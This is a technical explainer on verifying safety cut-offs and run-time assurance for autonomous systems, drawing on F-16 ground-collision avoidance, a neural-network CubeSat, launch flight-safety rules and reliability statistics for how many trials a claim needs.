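Run-time assurance is attractive because nobody has to prove the neural network safe. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 set of slides from Collins Aerospace, claims that the learned component "may still contain surprises" but that these cannot affect safety.

A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the drone within bounds from there. At each check, the monitor leaves the network in control only if the drone will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the network commands in between. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. So if the drone starts in a recoverable state, it will be in one at every later check. This proof doesn't depend on how the network works, which is why ASTM expects designers to be able to upgrade the untrusted component after certification without repeating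 most of the work.

When the monitor and backup are imperfect, safety again depends on the quality of the network. Suppose the network heads for the motorway on one flight in 100, and the combination of monitor and backup fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If these failures are independent, with no shared cause, the drone reaches the motorway on one flight in 100,000, or one in ten million with a better network that errs on one flight in 10,000. ASTM accordingly tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

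The proof also rests on four premises, and they are not equally secure.

Run-time monitoring assumes that somebody knows which states are unsafe. The Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. Cruise's robotaxi had no limit that meant "a person may be under the car", so a monitor that perfectly enforced its speed and lane limits would have let it drive on. Designers do not always need a formula for the whole unsafe region. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, a monitor can instead project the vehicle's path forward and check whether it breaks a constraint. That helps when the geometry is complicated, but someone still has to specify the constraint. Assuming that someone can do so is reasonable for an aircraft avoiding terrain but doubtful for a car on a busy street. The assumption is weaker still for a software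 agent told never to send out confidential information, because the agent's monitor would have to recognise a paraphrase.

The monitor's sensors must also be reliable. If the network and the monitor use the same satellite receiver, one false position can cause errors in both. ASTM addresses this with an input manager, which rejects impossible values and compares measurements with each other and with a model of how the aircraft moves. A position that jumps 200 metres in a second will fail that comparison. A position that drifts by 1 metre per second may pass as the effect of wind, and after a minute it will be wrong by 60 metres, the distance from the boundary to the motorway. Catching slow drift requires a separate source of position, such as a camera that matches the ground to a map.

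Switching speed is the premise that testers can check most directly, because they can time each step on the real computer. However, the time varies. A processor that normally responds in 0.2 seconds may take 0.9 when the network and the monitor both have a lot to calculate, and the Department of Defense notes that monitoring itself uses computing power. Designers can give the monitor its own processor and base the threshold on the longest delay instead of the average. To measure that delay, testers have to load the processor as heavily as it will ever be loaded.

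The hardest premise to support is that the backup can recover from every state in which it takes over. A controller that behaves strangely can put the drone in states the testers never tried. For example, the network might tip the drone on its side while descending fast, when the testers always started the backup from level flight. Nagarajan and colleagues propose comparing the controller's intended operating range with what the monitors and backups can handle, then either building more of them or forbidding the states they don't cover. For a simple backup and a good model of the drone, a mathematical proof may be able to show recovery across a whole range of speeds and angles. But the proof covers only the model, which probably doesn't include a propeller damaged by the manoeuvre that triggered the backup.

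Run-time assurance therefore moves verification to the monitor, the backup and the boundary between them. The Department of Defense lists this extra verification among the method's drawbacks. The method is still worthwhile where the components are simple and the hazard is easy to define. Designers also need not treat the controller as entirely unknown. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which designers took partial credit for tests the controller had already passed.

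### Running a fault-injection campaign

A campaign begins with a list of failure paths. The Department of Defense defines a failure path as a sequence of events that could lead to an error or an undesired outcome, and suggests checking for invalid inputs, slow or broken networks, software crashes, memory shortages, processes that compete for the same data, and security weaknesses. In one possible path for the parcel drone, the satellite receiver freezes, the monitor keeps reading the last good position, and the drone crosses the boundary without triggering the cut-off. In another, the backup program has crashed earlier without anyone noticing, so when the monitor triggers correctly, the switch connects the motors to a program that is no longer running.

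The second example matters because testers tend to break only the untrusted controller. ASTM requires designers to handle failures in the trusted components too. A frozen monitor may be more dangerous than a misbehaving network, since the drone can appear to work normally after losing its protection.

Testers then choose when each fault occurs. A frozen receiver does no harm in the depot, but it may be disastrous when the drone is flying towards the boundary, or when the backup is already braking and depends on a speed reading. Twenty faults, ten moments, five wind conditions and four speeds make 4,000 simulated flights. Injecting every pair of faults adds another 38,000, which enough computers could run overnight but which would be impossible to fly on a range. Search algorithms can reduce the number of flights. Hobbs and colleagues used adaptive stress testing, in which software searches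 for the conditions most likely to make the system fail.

After the simulation, testers move to hardware. It makes sense to repeat the flights that came closest to the motorway, but they should also repeat a random selection of those that looked harmless, since a flight may have looked harmless only because the simulator misrepresented the fault.

How testers introduce the fault also affects what they learn. If they overwrite the position in the monitor's memory, they bypass the input manager and cannot tell whether it would have rejected the value. Sending a false signal to the receiver tests the whole chain, but takes longer to arrange and is harder to repeat exactly. The Department of Defense recommends building a test interface that can alter sensor readings, insert software faults and override control algorithms. It also recommends recording the system's internal state so engineers can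 distinguish a coding error from bad training data or a faulty sensor.

There is some evidence that both stages, simulation and physical testing, are worthwhile. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to grasp space debris, for which researchers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and applying the right force. Run-time monitors detected the faults the researchers injected. The physical testbed also revealed hardware limitations where the requirements had appeared satisfied in simulation. Testing only in simulation would miss this kind of discrepancy, although the evidence comes from one laboratory system.

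For scoring, ASTM's description of how a monitored system can behave provides a convenient scale:

| What happened after the fault | How to score it |
|---|---|
| The drone never reached the trigger threshold | No demand, so neither a pass nor a failure |
| The backup took over and later returned control safely | Response and recovery both passed |
| The backup kept the drone within bounds but could not return control | Response passed, and the mission ended |
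| The drone crossed the outer limit | Failure |

Leaving out flights in which the cut-off was not needed makes a large difference to the measured success rate. Suppose testers inject a fault in each of 1,000 flights, and the drone approaches the limit in 100 of them and crosses it in five. Counting every flight gives a success rate of 99.5%, but the cut-off worked in only 95% of the flights in which it was needed. Testers should also fly the same routes without faults to count false activations.

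When engineers repair a fault, they should keep its test and rerun it after every software change. The Department of Defense recommends automating these tests and documenting how to reproduce each failure. It also acknowledges that mapping every failure path in a complex system is difficult and that tests may miss faults with delayed effects. For example, a ten-minute flight will not reveal a memory leak that takes six hours to stop the monitor.

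Even a thorough fault-injection campaign does not directly show how often a system will fail in service, because testers choose the faults. They may inject a frozen receiver as often as a cracked propeller, although one is far more common than the other. A campaign is more useful for finding weaknesses and confirming that specific responses work.

IEEE 7009-2024, an engineering standard on fail-safe design, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Its scope includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, and for improving systems that do badly. A related IEEE project, P7009.1, covers interventions when a system behaves abnormally. A grade is more informative than a pass, but a "strong" grade for the parcel drone would mean little unless the buyer knew which faults the testers had injected and at what speeds.

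### The F-16's automatic ground-collision system

The best-documented success of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which prevents a fighter pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots can lose consciousness under high acceleration, and busy pilots may concentrate on a target and forget their altitude. ASTM uses a system of this type as its worked example and treats the pilot as the untrusted controller.

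The computer combines the aircraft's position and performance with a stored map of the terrain to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In ASTM's example, the pilot regains control once the aircraft is heading clear of the nearby terrain. F-16 pilots can also override the manoeuvre.

The switching limit follows the same pattern as the parcel drone's. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 140 metres of height during a five-g pull-up. If it first takes a second to roll level, it loses another 100 metres. At 250 metres per second, it loses about 210 metres in the pull-up alone. The limit must also include a margin for errors in the map and the measured height.

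The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, the second was not to impede the pilot, and the third was to avoid collisions. This order makes sense for an aircraft that has to fly low on purpose. An unwanted pull-up could spoil an attack or put the aircraft in the path of another, and pilots who experienced many of them would turn the system off.

It is hard to decide which automatic pull-ups are unwanted, because nobody can know what the pilot would have done a moment later. The developers had test pilots dive towards terrain and recover as late as they were willing to, and counted an automatic pull-up as a nuisance if it started earlier than that. This bases the threshold on real flying instead of an arbitrary height. However, the threshold depends on the pilots chosen, since a cautious pilot recovers earlier than an aggressive one and would tolerate an earlier intervention.

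Flight tests on a modified F-16D began in 2009 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters, reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure by the time testing ended in autumn 2010. Because the crews created the dangerous dives deliberately, the system had to act far more often than it would have in years of normal flying. The crews were alert and expected each pull-up, so the results are stronger evidence about the computer and the manoeuvre than about a surprised or half-conscious pilot.

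Experience in service fills part of that gap. When a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a hard turn, the system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student woke and pulled harder. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the company's Israeli chief executive gave the same numbers, as a minimum, when announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system. The total may be out of date, because it also appears in a company article that describes the system's 2019 introduction on the F-35 as still to come.

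Each save is persuasive on its own, since an unconscious pilot in a dive has few other ways to survive. But calculating a success rate would also require the number of times the system failed to prevent a crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these fatal accidents, which would prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. A count of saves cannot confirm that estimate.

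### A neural network in orbit

Hobbs and colleagues, most of them at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US space programme, have applied a similar approach to a spacecraft controlled by a neural network. They want to break a cycle in which operators do not trust such systems enough to test them in orbit, and cannot gain that trust without testing them.

The framework adds real components in stages. It starts with simple simulations, moves to detailed ones, and then runs the software on the spacecraft's processor while a simulator calculates the resulting motion. The next stage adds real control electronics, sensors and actuators. If the spacecraft relies on cameras or has to make contact with another object, robot arms or low-friction floors can imitate its movement. At every stage, the controller's commands change what it encounters next, so the tests show the effects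 of its decisions, whereas replaying recorded data would show only that the software runs.

The test case was a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. Its neural network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the processor and eight with the control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in calculating the pointing commands and showed that the network issued commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between them.

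In orbit, the network turned the sensor away as the Sun approached and kept the required distance. The ground tests matched the flight closely, with the spacecraft's orientation differing by less than 5 degrees most of the time. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the real starting conditions. The match shows that the simulators represented the spacecraft well, but an operator trying to predict a flight would not know those conditions so precisely.

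The spacecraft work involves a watchdog, which monitors the network's internal activity and predicts when its performance will decline, and a guardrail, which intervenes to enforce a limit. When the team applied the watchdog to the flight data, the performance it predicted began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, and the sensor moved outside its 30-degree target range at about 1,250 seconds. A warning of nearly six minutes would be useful, but the sensor left that range because the network was correctly avoiding the Sun. The result shows that the watchdog can anticipate a conflict between two goals, but it is little evidence of whether the watchdog would notice a broken network.

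Hobbs and colleagues have not yet included faulty sensors or actuators in their hardware tests, and they leave the guardrail's results to a later paper. An obvious next test would be to give the network a Sun direction that is wrong by 20 degrees, give the guardrail the correct one, and check whether the guardrail turns the sensor away before it reaches the 45-degree limit.

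## How many trials a reliability claim needs

To measure how often the cut-off will fail in service, testers have to sample demands at random instead of choosing the faults themselves, so that each cause, wind speed and angle of approach is about as common in the trials as in real strays. Then they count the failures. The number of trials they need depends on how reliable they want to show the cut-off to be, and how sure they want to be of that result.

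### The zero-failure rule

Let *R* be the cut-off's reliability, the share of demands on which it works. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is *R*ⁿ. A cut-off that works on only 95% of demands will pass ten trials in a row about 60% of the time, so ten passes are weak evidence. It will pass 59 in a row less than 5% of the time, and a worse cut-off will do so even less often. Testers who see 59 passes and no failures can therefore claim a reliability of at least 0.95 at 95% confidence.

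In general, testers who want confidence *C* need *R*ⁿ to be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure rule:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

For a reliability of 0.95 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 trials. For 0.999 it gives 2,995. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives approximately the number of trials needed.

A test's confidence level limits the chance that it will pass a cut-off less reliable than claimed. At 95% confidence, that chance is at most 5%. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. Using 50% here would reduce the 2,995 trials to 693, but a cut-off just below the required reliability would then pass about half the time.

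The rule allows no failures. If testers decide in advance to permit one or two, they need more trials for the same claim:

| Reliability, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Allowing one failure requires nearly 60% more trials, but it makes the test less likely to reject a good design. A cut-off that fails on only one demand in 10,000, ten times better than the last row requires, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials and being rejected. The longer test, which allows one failure, has about an 8% chance of rejecting it.

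These numbers assume that the cut-off does not change during testing. If engineers repair it after a failure, they are testing a new cut-off and should restart the count at zero, because even a repair that looks like an obvious improvement can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure.

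The trials also have to vary as real demands do. Testing 59 strays on one calm afternoon provides little evidence about performance on windy days, and replaying an identical simulated flight 59 times may count as only one trial.

The same rule applies to false activations, with normal flights as the trials. In the earlier example, the cut-off broke even at a false-activation rate of just under 1%. Demonstrating that rate takes about 300 flights without a false activation. To remove nine-tenths of the harm, the cut-off could fire falsely on no more than one normal flight in 1,250, which takes about 3,740 such flights to demonstrate. A depot that makes 100 flights a day would need a little over five weeks to complete them.

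### Rockets that nobody can afford to destroy

US launch regulations use the last row of the table. A flight safety system ends the flight of a rocket that has left its safe path, for example by shutting down the engines or setting off explosives. Section 450.145 requires a "highly reliable" flight safety system to have a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. According to guidance in the Federal Register (2025), an operator that relies on ending the flight needs this grade of system if any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average in uncontrolled areas. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough. In March, the FAA (2026) announced that all launch licensing would come under these regulations, known as Part 450.

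Demonstrating a reliability of 0.999 directly would mean launching 2,995 rockets, sending each one off course and destroying it. Operators instead support the figure with analysis and component tests. The older launch rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required them to predict reliability with a statistically valid model of the system. The model had to account for single failure points, which are parts whose failure alone defeats the system, and for sneak circuits, which are unintended paths for electric current. The 0.999 requirement applied separately to the equipment on the rocket and to the command system on the ground. If each has a reliability of 0.999 and both have to work, their combined reliability is 0.998.

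Redundancy reduces the number of trials needed to support the prediction. Suppose a rocket carries two chains of receiver, battery and detonator, and either chain can end the flight. If each chain works 97% of the time and they fail independently, both fail 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of the time, so the pair's reliability is 0.9991. Showing that a chain has a reliability of 0.97 at 95% confidence takes only 99 trials on a test stand, without a rocket. But if 5% of each chain's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of batteries, the pair fails about 0.0023 of the time and misses the requirement.

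Measuring a margin can replace many pass-or-fail trials. Suppose the firing circuit supplies 5 amps. If testers fire 20 detonators at 5 amps and all work, the zero-failure rule supports a reliability of only 0.86. If they instead raise the current slowly and every detonator fires between 1.8 and 2.2 amps, failure at 5 amps looks very unlikely. Qualification tests beyond the predicted operating conditions serve a similar purpose, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation* requires them for the less reliable grade of flight safety system.

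This reasoning works best for hardware. It assumes that performance changes smoothly with stress, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no identifiable stress and does not change smoothly. A program that handles wind speeds of 5 and 15 metres per second may crash at exactly 12.8 because of a rounding error, and testing below 5 or above 15 would not reveal the fault.

The 0.999 is therefore a prediction that depends on a model, and operators don't all support it with the same tests. According to SpARC, a committee that advises the FAA on its launch rules, the FAA accepts two standards from the federal test ranges as a way to meet section 450.145, after the range and the operator have tailored them to the vehicle. Tailoring is reasonable because small and large rockets have different equipment, but anyone comparing two compliant systems has to look at the tailored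 tests behind each number.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some requirements are far stricter than 0.999. Littlewood and Strigini cite the usual requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

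In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A sound estimate would need several failures and so take even longer.

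Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a period without failures. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a system which has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will survive another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Without prior knowledge of a system's reliability, an observer who has seen 1,000 failure-free hours can expect another 1,000 with a probability of 50%, and another million with a probability of about 0.1%. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require observing a billion first. Prior knowledge helps less than one might hope. In one example, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000 must more or less believe, before testing starts, that the system will last the million.

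Debugging does not close the gap, because the frequent faults are found and repaired first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures, and testing had taken 22 times that average. After 130 failures the average had risen to 1,054, but testing had taken 70 times the new average. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates of six experimental programs to the billion-mission requirement. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take 340,000 years.

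The requirement for road vehicles is looser, but testing still cannot meet it before fielding. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table gives their results at 95% confidence, with the time 100 cars would need if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour.

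| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The first row applies the zero-failure rule. The test in the second row would require about 96 deaths, which is reason enough not to run it. The mileage in the last row gives cars that really are 20% safer an 80% chance of passing. If they were only 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

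Companies have since driven much further than test fleets could in 2016. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. That is more than the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for detecting a 20% reduction in injuries, but only 62% of the shortest distance they calculated for deaths. Waymo's software changed over those miles, and it drove most of them after it had begun carrying passengers. The mileage therefore could not have supported the decision to start the service, though it is useful evidence for deciding whether to expand it.

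Butler and Finelli confine their argument to failure rates below about one in 10 million hours, so it does not rule out measuring software reliability at ordinary levels. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worries that standards will omit quantification because it is not always practical, and that engineers who only follow the standards will miss chances to reduce risk. His position seems more relevant to a parcel drone's cut-off, which needs to work on perhaps 999 demands in 1,000.

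### Testing per demand

A countermeasure makes the problem easier because it divides a very rare event into two less rare ones. Suppose one drone flight in 10,000 strays, and the cut-off fails on one demand in 1,000. If every uncorrected stray does harm, the rate of harm from strays is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

To directly confirm a rate of one harm in 10 million flights, the depot would have to make about 30 million flights without harm. At 100 flights a day, that would take more than 800 years.

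Testing the two parts separately is much quicker. Testers can stage 2,995 strays and check that the cut-off works every time. At 12 an hour, that is about a month of working days. The stray rate comes from ordinary flights, and about 30,000 of them without a stray would support a rate of one in 10,000. If the true rate is close to that, a few strays will probably occur and the depot will need more flights. With five strays, for example, it would need about 105,000, or not quite three years of flying. (If each part has 95% confidence, the confidence that both claims hold is at least 90%.)

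Butler and Finelli calculated that this kind of shortcut could let testers demonstrate even extreme reliability in a system that receives inputs rarely but can process each one quickly in a test. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a million years of testing falls to about 16 months. They considered the shortcut of little use for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. A safeguard that acts only on rare demands is closer to the one-input-a-day case.

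However, the shortcut covers only missed activations, so testers still need ordinary flights to count false activations. It also does not apply to strays caused by an attacker, because the attacker decides how often they happen and can choose the ones the cut-off handles worst.

### Causes that defeat both layers

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the cut-off is no more likely to fail during a real stray than during a staged one, which is often untrue. A frozen satellite receiver, for example, can make the drone stray and also prevent the cut-off from detecting it. If testers stage strays by programming a route across the boundary, the receiver works every time, so the trials never test this shared cause of failure.

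Let *b* be the share of strays with a cause that also disables the cut-off, and let *q* be the cut-off's failure rate on all other strays. Then

P(cut-off fails | stray) = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*

With *q* at one in 1,000 and one flight in 10,000 straying, the results are:

| Strays with a shared cause | How often a flight does harm |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 5 million |
| 1% | 1 in 910,000 |
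| 10% | 1 in 99,000 |

If 10% of strays have a shared cause, harm is about 100 times more frequent than the multiplication gave. Improving the cut-off in other respects would make almost no difference, because even if *q* were zero, harm would still occur on one flight in 100,000.

To keep harm within twice the original figure, the depot would have to show that no more than about one stray in 1,000 has a shared cause. By the zero-failure rule, it would have to investigate nearly 3,000 real strays and find no shared cause among them. At one stray in 10,000 flights, that would take about 30 million flights, the same number the depot needed originally.

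Butler and Finelli make the same point about backup programs. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and overstate the time between joint failures by a factor of 1,000. Because joint failures are so rare, measuring their rate by testing presents the original difficulty again.

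Experimental evidence shows that independence can fail even when people work separately. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 versions of one program, written by different people from the same specification. As Butler and Finelli describe it, the researchers ran the versions on a million inputs, and a version failed on 0.07% of them on average. Two independent versions with that failure rate would fail together on about one input in two million. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicted, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

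Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, which can explain this result even if neither programmer copied or influenced the other. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, every version fails on 7% of the hard ones, and none fails on the rest. Each version then has the average failure rate of 0.07%. But two versions fail together on 1% × 7% × 7% of inputs, or about one in 20,000, which is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent.

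A second layer is still worth using despite the experiment's results. Butler and Finelli note that the credibility of such experiments is debated, and stress that the results apply directly only to programs that fail fairly often. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diverse versions bring some increase in reliability over a single version. A geofence cut-off also does a different, much simpler job than the navigation program it guards, so the two share fewer hard cases than two versions of the same program would, though they may still depend on the same receiver, battery and map.

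Since testing cannot settle the question, most of the evidence has to come from the design. Engineers can list everything that the navigation and the cut-off both depend on, remove what they can, and inject a fault into each item that remains. If a separate receiver and battery for the cut-off eliminate most of the shared causes, the drone moves up the table. Investigating every real stray is also worthwhile. Thirty strays with no shared cause would show only that fewer than about 10% of strays have one, but a single stray with a shared cause would refute the claim of one harm in 10 million flights.

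### Ways to need fewer trials

Importance sampling runs more trials in the conditions where failures are likely, then weights the results to match how often those conditions occur in service. Suppose strong gusts occur in 1% of strays, and the cut-off fails in 10% of those and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is one in 1,000. With ordinary sampling, testers would need about 96 failures, and therefore about 96,000 strays, to estimate that rate within 20%. If they make half of the trials gusty, they need about 1,900. Each gusty trial then counts as 0.02 of an ordinary one, because gusts are 50 times as common in the test as in service, and each calm trial counts as 1.98.

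The method assumes that testers know how common gusts are. If the true share is 2% rather than 1%, the failure rate is twice their estimate, however many trials they run. It also assumes that they know which conditions cause failures. An unsuspected fault in the cut-off that appears in one of every 2,000 strays in calm air would raise the failure rate by half, but the 950 or so calm trials would have about a 60% chance of missing it.

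Engineers cannot simply guess which situations are dangerous in complicated traffic, so some use machine learning to find them. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to make risky manoeuvres around the vehicle under test. They removed uneventful moments from the training data, because these make up most of traffic and teach the software almost nothing. They then weighted the results to recover the crash rate in normal traffic. They tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing by ordinary driving.

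A thousandfold speed-up would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 275,000, which a test fleet can manage. But the weights come from a model of how often human drivers behave in each way. If the model makes sudden lane changes half as common as they are, the estimated crash rate will be too low. The estimate will also leave out crashes with causes outside the model, such as a mattress falling from a lorry. Learned scenarios are therefore stronger evidence for comparing two versions of a car in the same traffic model than for an absolute death rate.

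Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the number of trials by counting evidence from before the test, such as a proof of the code or the developer's record. Testers do not have to describe their beliefs in full. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the cut-off fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, and the requirement is one in 1,000. The method fills in the rest as unfavourably as possible. It puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where the cut-off breaks the requirement but is hardest to catch. After *n* passes, the probability that the cut-off meets the requirement is at least

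0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 830 passes, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. With a starting belief of 70%, the engineers need about 2,330 passes, and with 50% they need 3,270, so a weak belief saves nothing. (The two methods do not mean quite the same thing by 95%, because the Bayesian figure is a probability about the cut-off itself.)

The result depends on whether the engineers can justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for relying on a developer's record. After *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Eight successes in eight similar projects would give 90%. But showing that each of those eight cut-offs failed on no more than one demand in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 failure-free demands for each. A new company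 almost certainly would not have that record, but a developer with a large fleet in service might, and could rely on it if the new cut-off resembles the old ones.

Sequential tests save trials by letting testers stop when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose they want at most about a 5% chance of rejecting a cut-off that fails once in 10,000 demands, and the same chance of accepting one that fails once in 1,000. A fixed-length test would need 6,294 trials, with two failures permitted. In a standard sequential test, they accept the cut-off after 3,270 trials without a failure, or after about 5,830 with one. They reject it if a second failure occurs within about the first 1,840 trials. Testers need about 4,000 trials on average for a good cut-off, and they usually reject a bad one much sooner.

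Testers have to fix these stopping rules before they begin. Suppose a team plans to accept a cut-off if it completes 2,995 trials with no failures, but sees one failure and extends the test to 4,742 trials because the table permits one failure there. A cut-off that fails once in 1,000 demands now has two chances to pass, and its probability of acceptance rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the team instead restarts the whole test after each failure, with up to five attempts, the same cut-off has a 23% chance of passing, and a buyer who sees only the final attempt will find 2,995 trials and no failures.

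## Whether results from a testbed hold in the field

A run of 2,995 staged strays without a failure is evidence about one range, one season and one version of the drone. The depot needs to know what will happen over other ground in later months. To get from "it worked here" to "it will work there", testers have to rely on five premises:

- The test conditions cover the conditions in the field.
- Any simulator they used errs by a known amount.
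- The fielded version is the tested one.
- People behave as they did in the test.
- The system does not behave differently because someone is testing it.

If one of these is false, more trials of the same kind will not correct the estimate. Suppose 98% of strays happen over land, where the cut-off fails on one demand in 1,000. The other 2% happen over a lake, where reflections make the height sensor misread and the cut-off fails half the time. The overall failure rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the rate over land. If the range has no lake, another 30,000 strays there would only refine the estimate of the rate over land.

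### Covering the operational design domain

To check the first premise, engineers divide the operational design domain into factors, such as wind and battery charge, and each factor into a few levels. Four factors with three levels each give 81 combinations, which is a lot to stage on a range. Combinatorial testing uses a much smaller set in which every pair of levels still occurs at least once. Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 54 to cover. One flight covers six of them, so nine flights can be enough:

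| Flight | Wind | Parcel | Battery | Ground below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | None | Full | Field |
| 2 | Calm | Light | Half | Wood |
| 3 | Calm | Heavy | Low | Lake |
| 4 | Moderate | None | Half | Lake |
| 5 | Moderate | Light | Low | Field |
| 6 | Moderate | Heavy | Full | Wood |
| 7 | Strong | None | Low | Wood |
| 8 | Strong | Light | Full | Lake |
| 9 | Strong | Heavy | Half | Field |

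If strong wind and a low battery together defeat the cut-off, flight 7 will expose the fault, but all nine flights will miss it if it also requires a heavy parcel. Covering every three-way combination takes 27 flights. The reduction in flights grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 flights can cover every pair of levels and fewer than 70 can cover every triple.

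The case for stopping at pairs or triples comes from studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that most of the software failures they examined depended on one or two conditions, and none on more than six. Neural networks may not follow this pattern. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, warns that they often fail in brittle and unintuitive ways when their input data are noisy or corrupted. Nine flights are also far too few to estimate how often the cut-off fails.

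Testing at set levels leaves gaps, and boundary search looks for the point in a gap where a pass turns into a failure. In the earlier example, a drone that crossed the boundary in still air stopped 15 metres short of the motorway, and one with a tailwind of 5 metres per second overran it. An engineer can repeatedly halve the interval between those wind speeds in simulation. With a tailwind of 2.5 metres per second, the drone stops less than 2 metres short. It overruns at 3.75, at 3.1 and, by about 10 centimetres, at 2.8. These four simulated flights place the limit between 2.5 and 2.8 metres per second, below the 10 that the operational design domain allows.

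Halving the interval works when it contains only one limit. With several factors, the limit becomes a surface, and a detailed simulator may be too slow to trace it. The Department of Defense suggests fitting a surrogate model, a fast approximation built from a planned set of simulator runs, and using it to choose which live tests to fly. Engineers have to check the surrogate for overfitting, since it may match the runs it was built from but be wrong between them.

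All these methods vary only the factors someone has listed. If nobody lists the number of drones that need help at once, every test will probably involve one drone.

### Validating a simulator for a stated use

A simulator needs to be accurate only about what the decision depends on. The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of simulated and real results as well as their averages. Suppose real and simulated drones both travel 45 metres on average after a cut-off, but the standard deviation is 5 metres in reality and 1 metre in the simulator. If the distances follow a normal distribution, about one real drone in 740 would reach a motorway 60 metres away, while a simulated drone practically never would. The simulator would be good enough for planning delivery times, but relying on it to judge whether the cut-off is safe would be dangerous.

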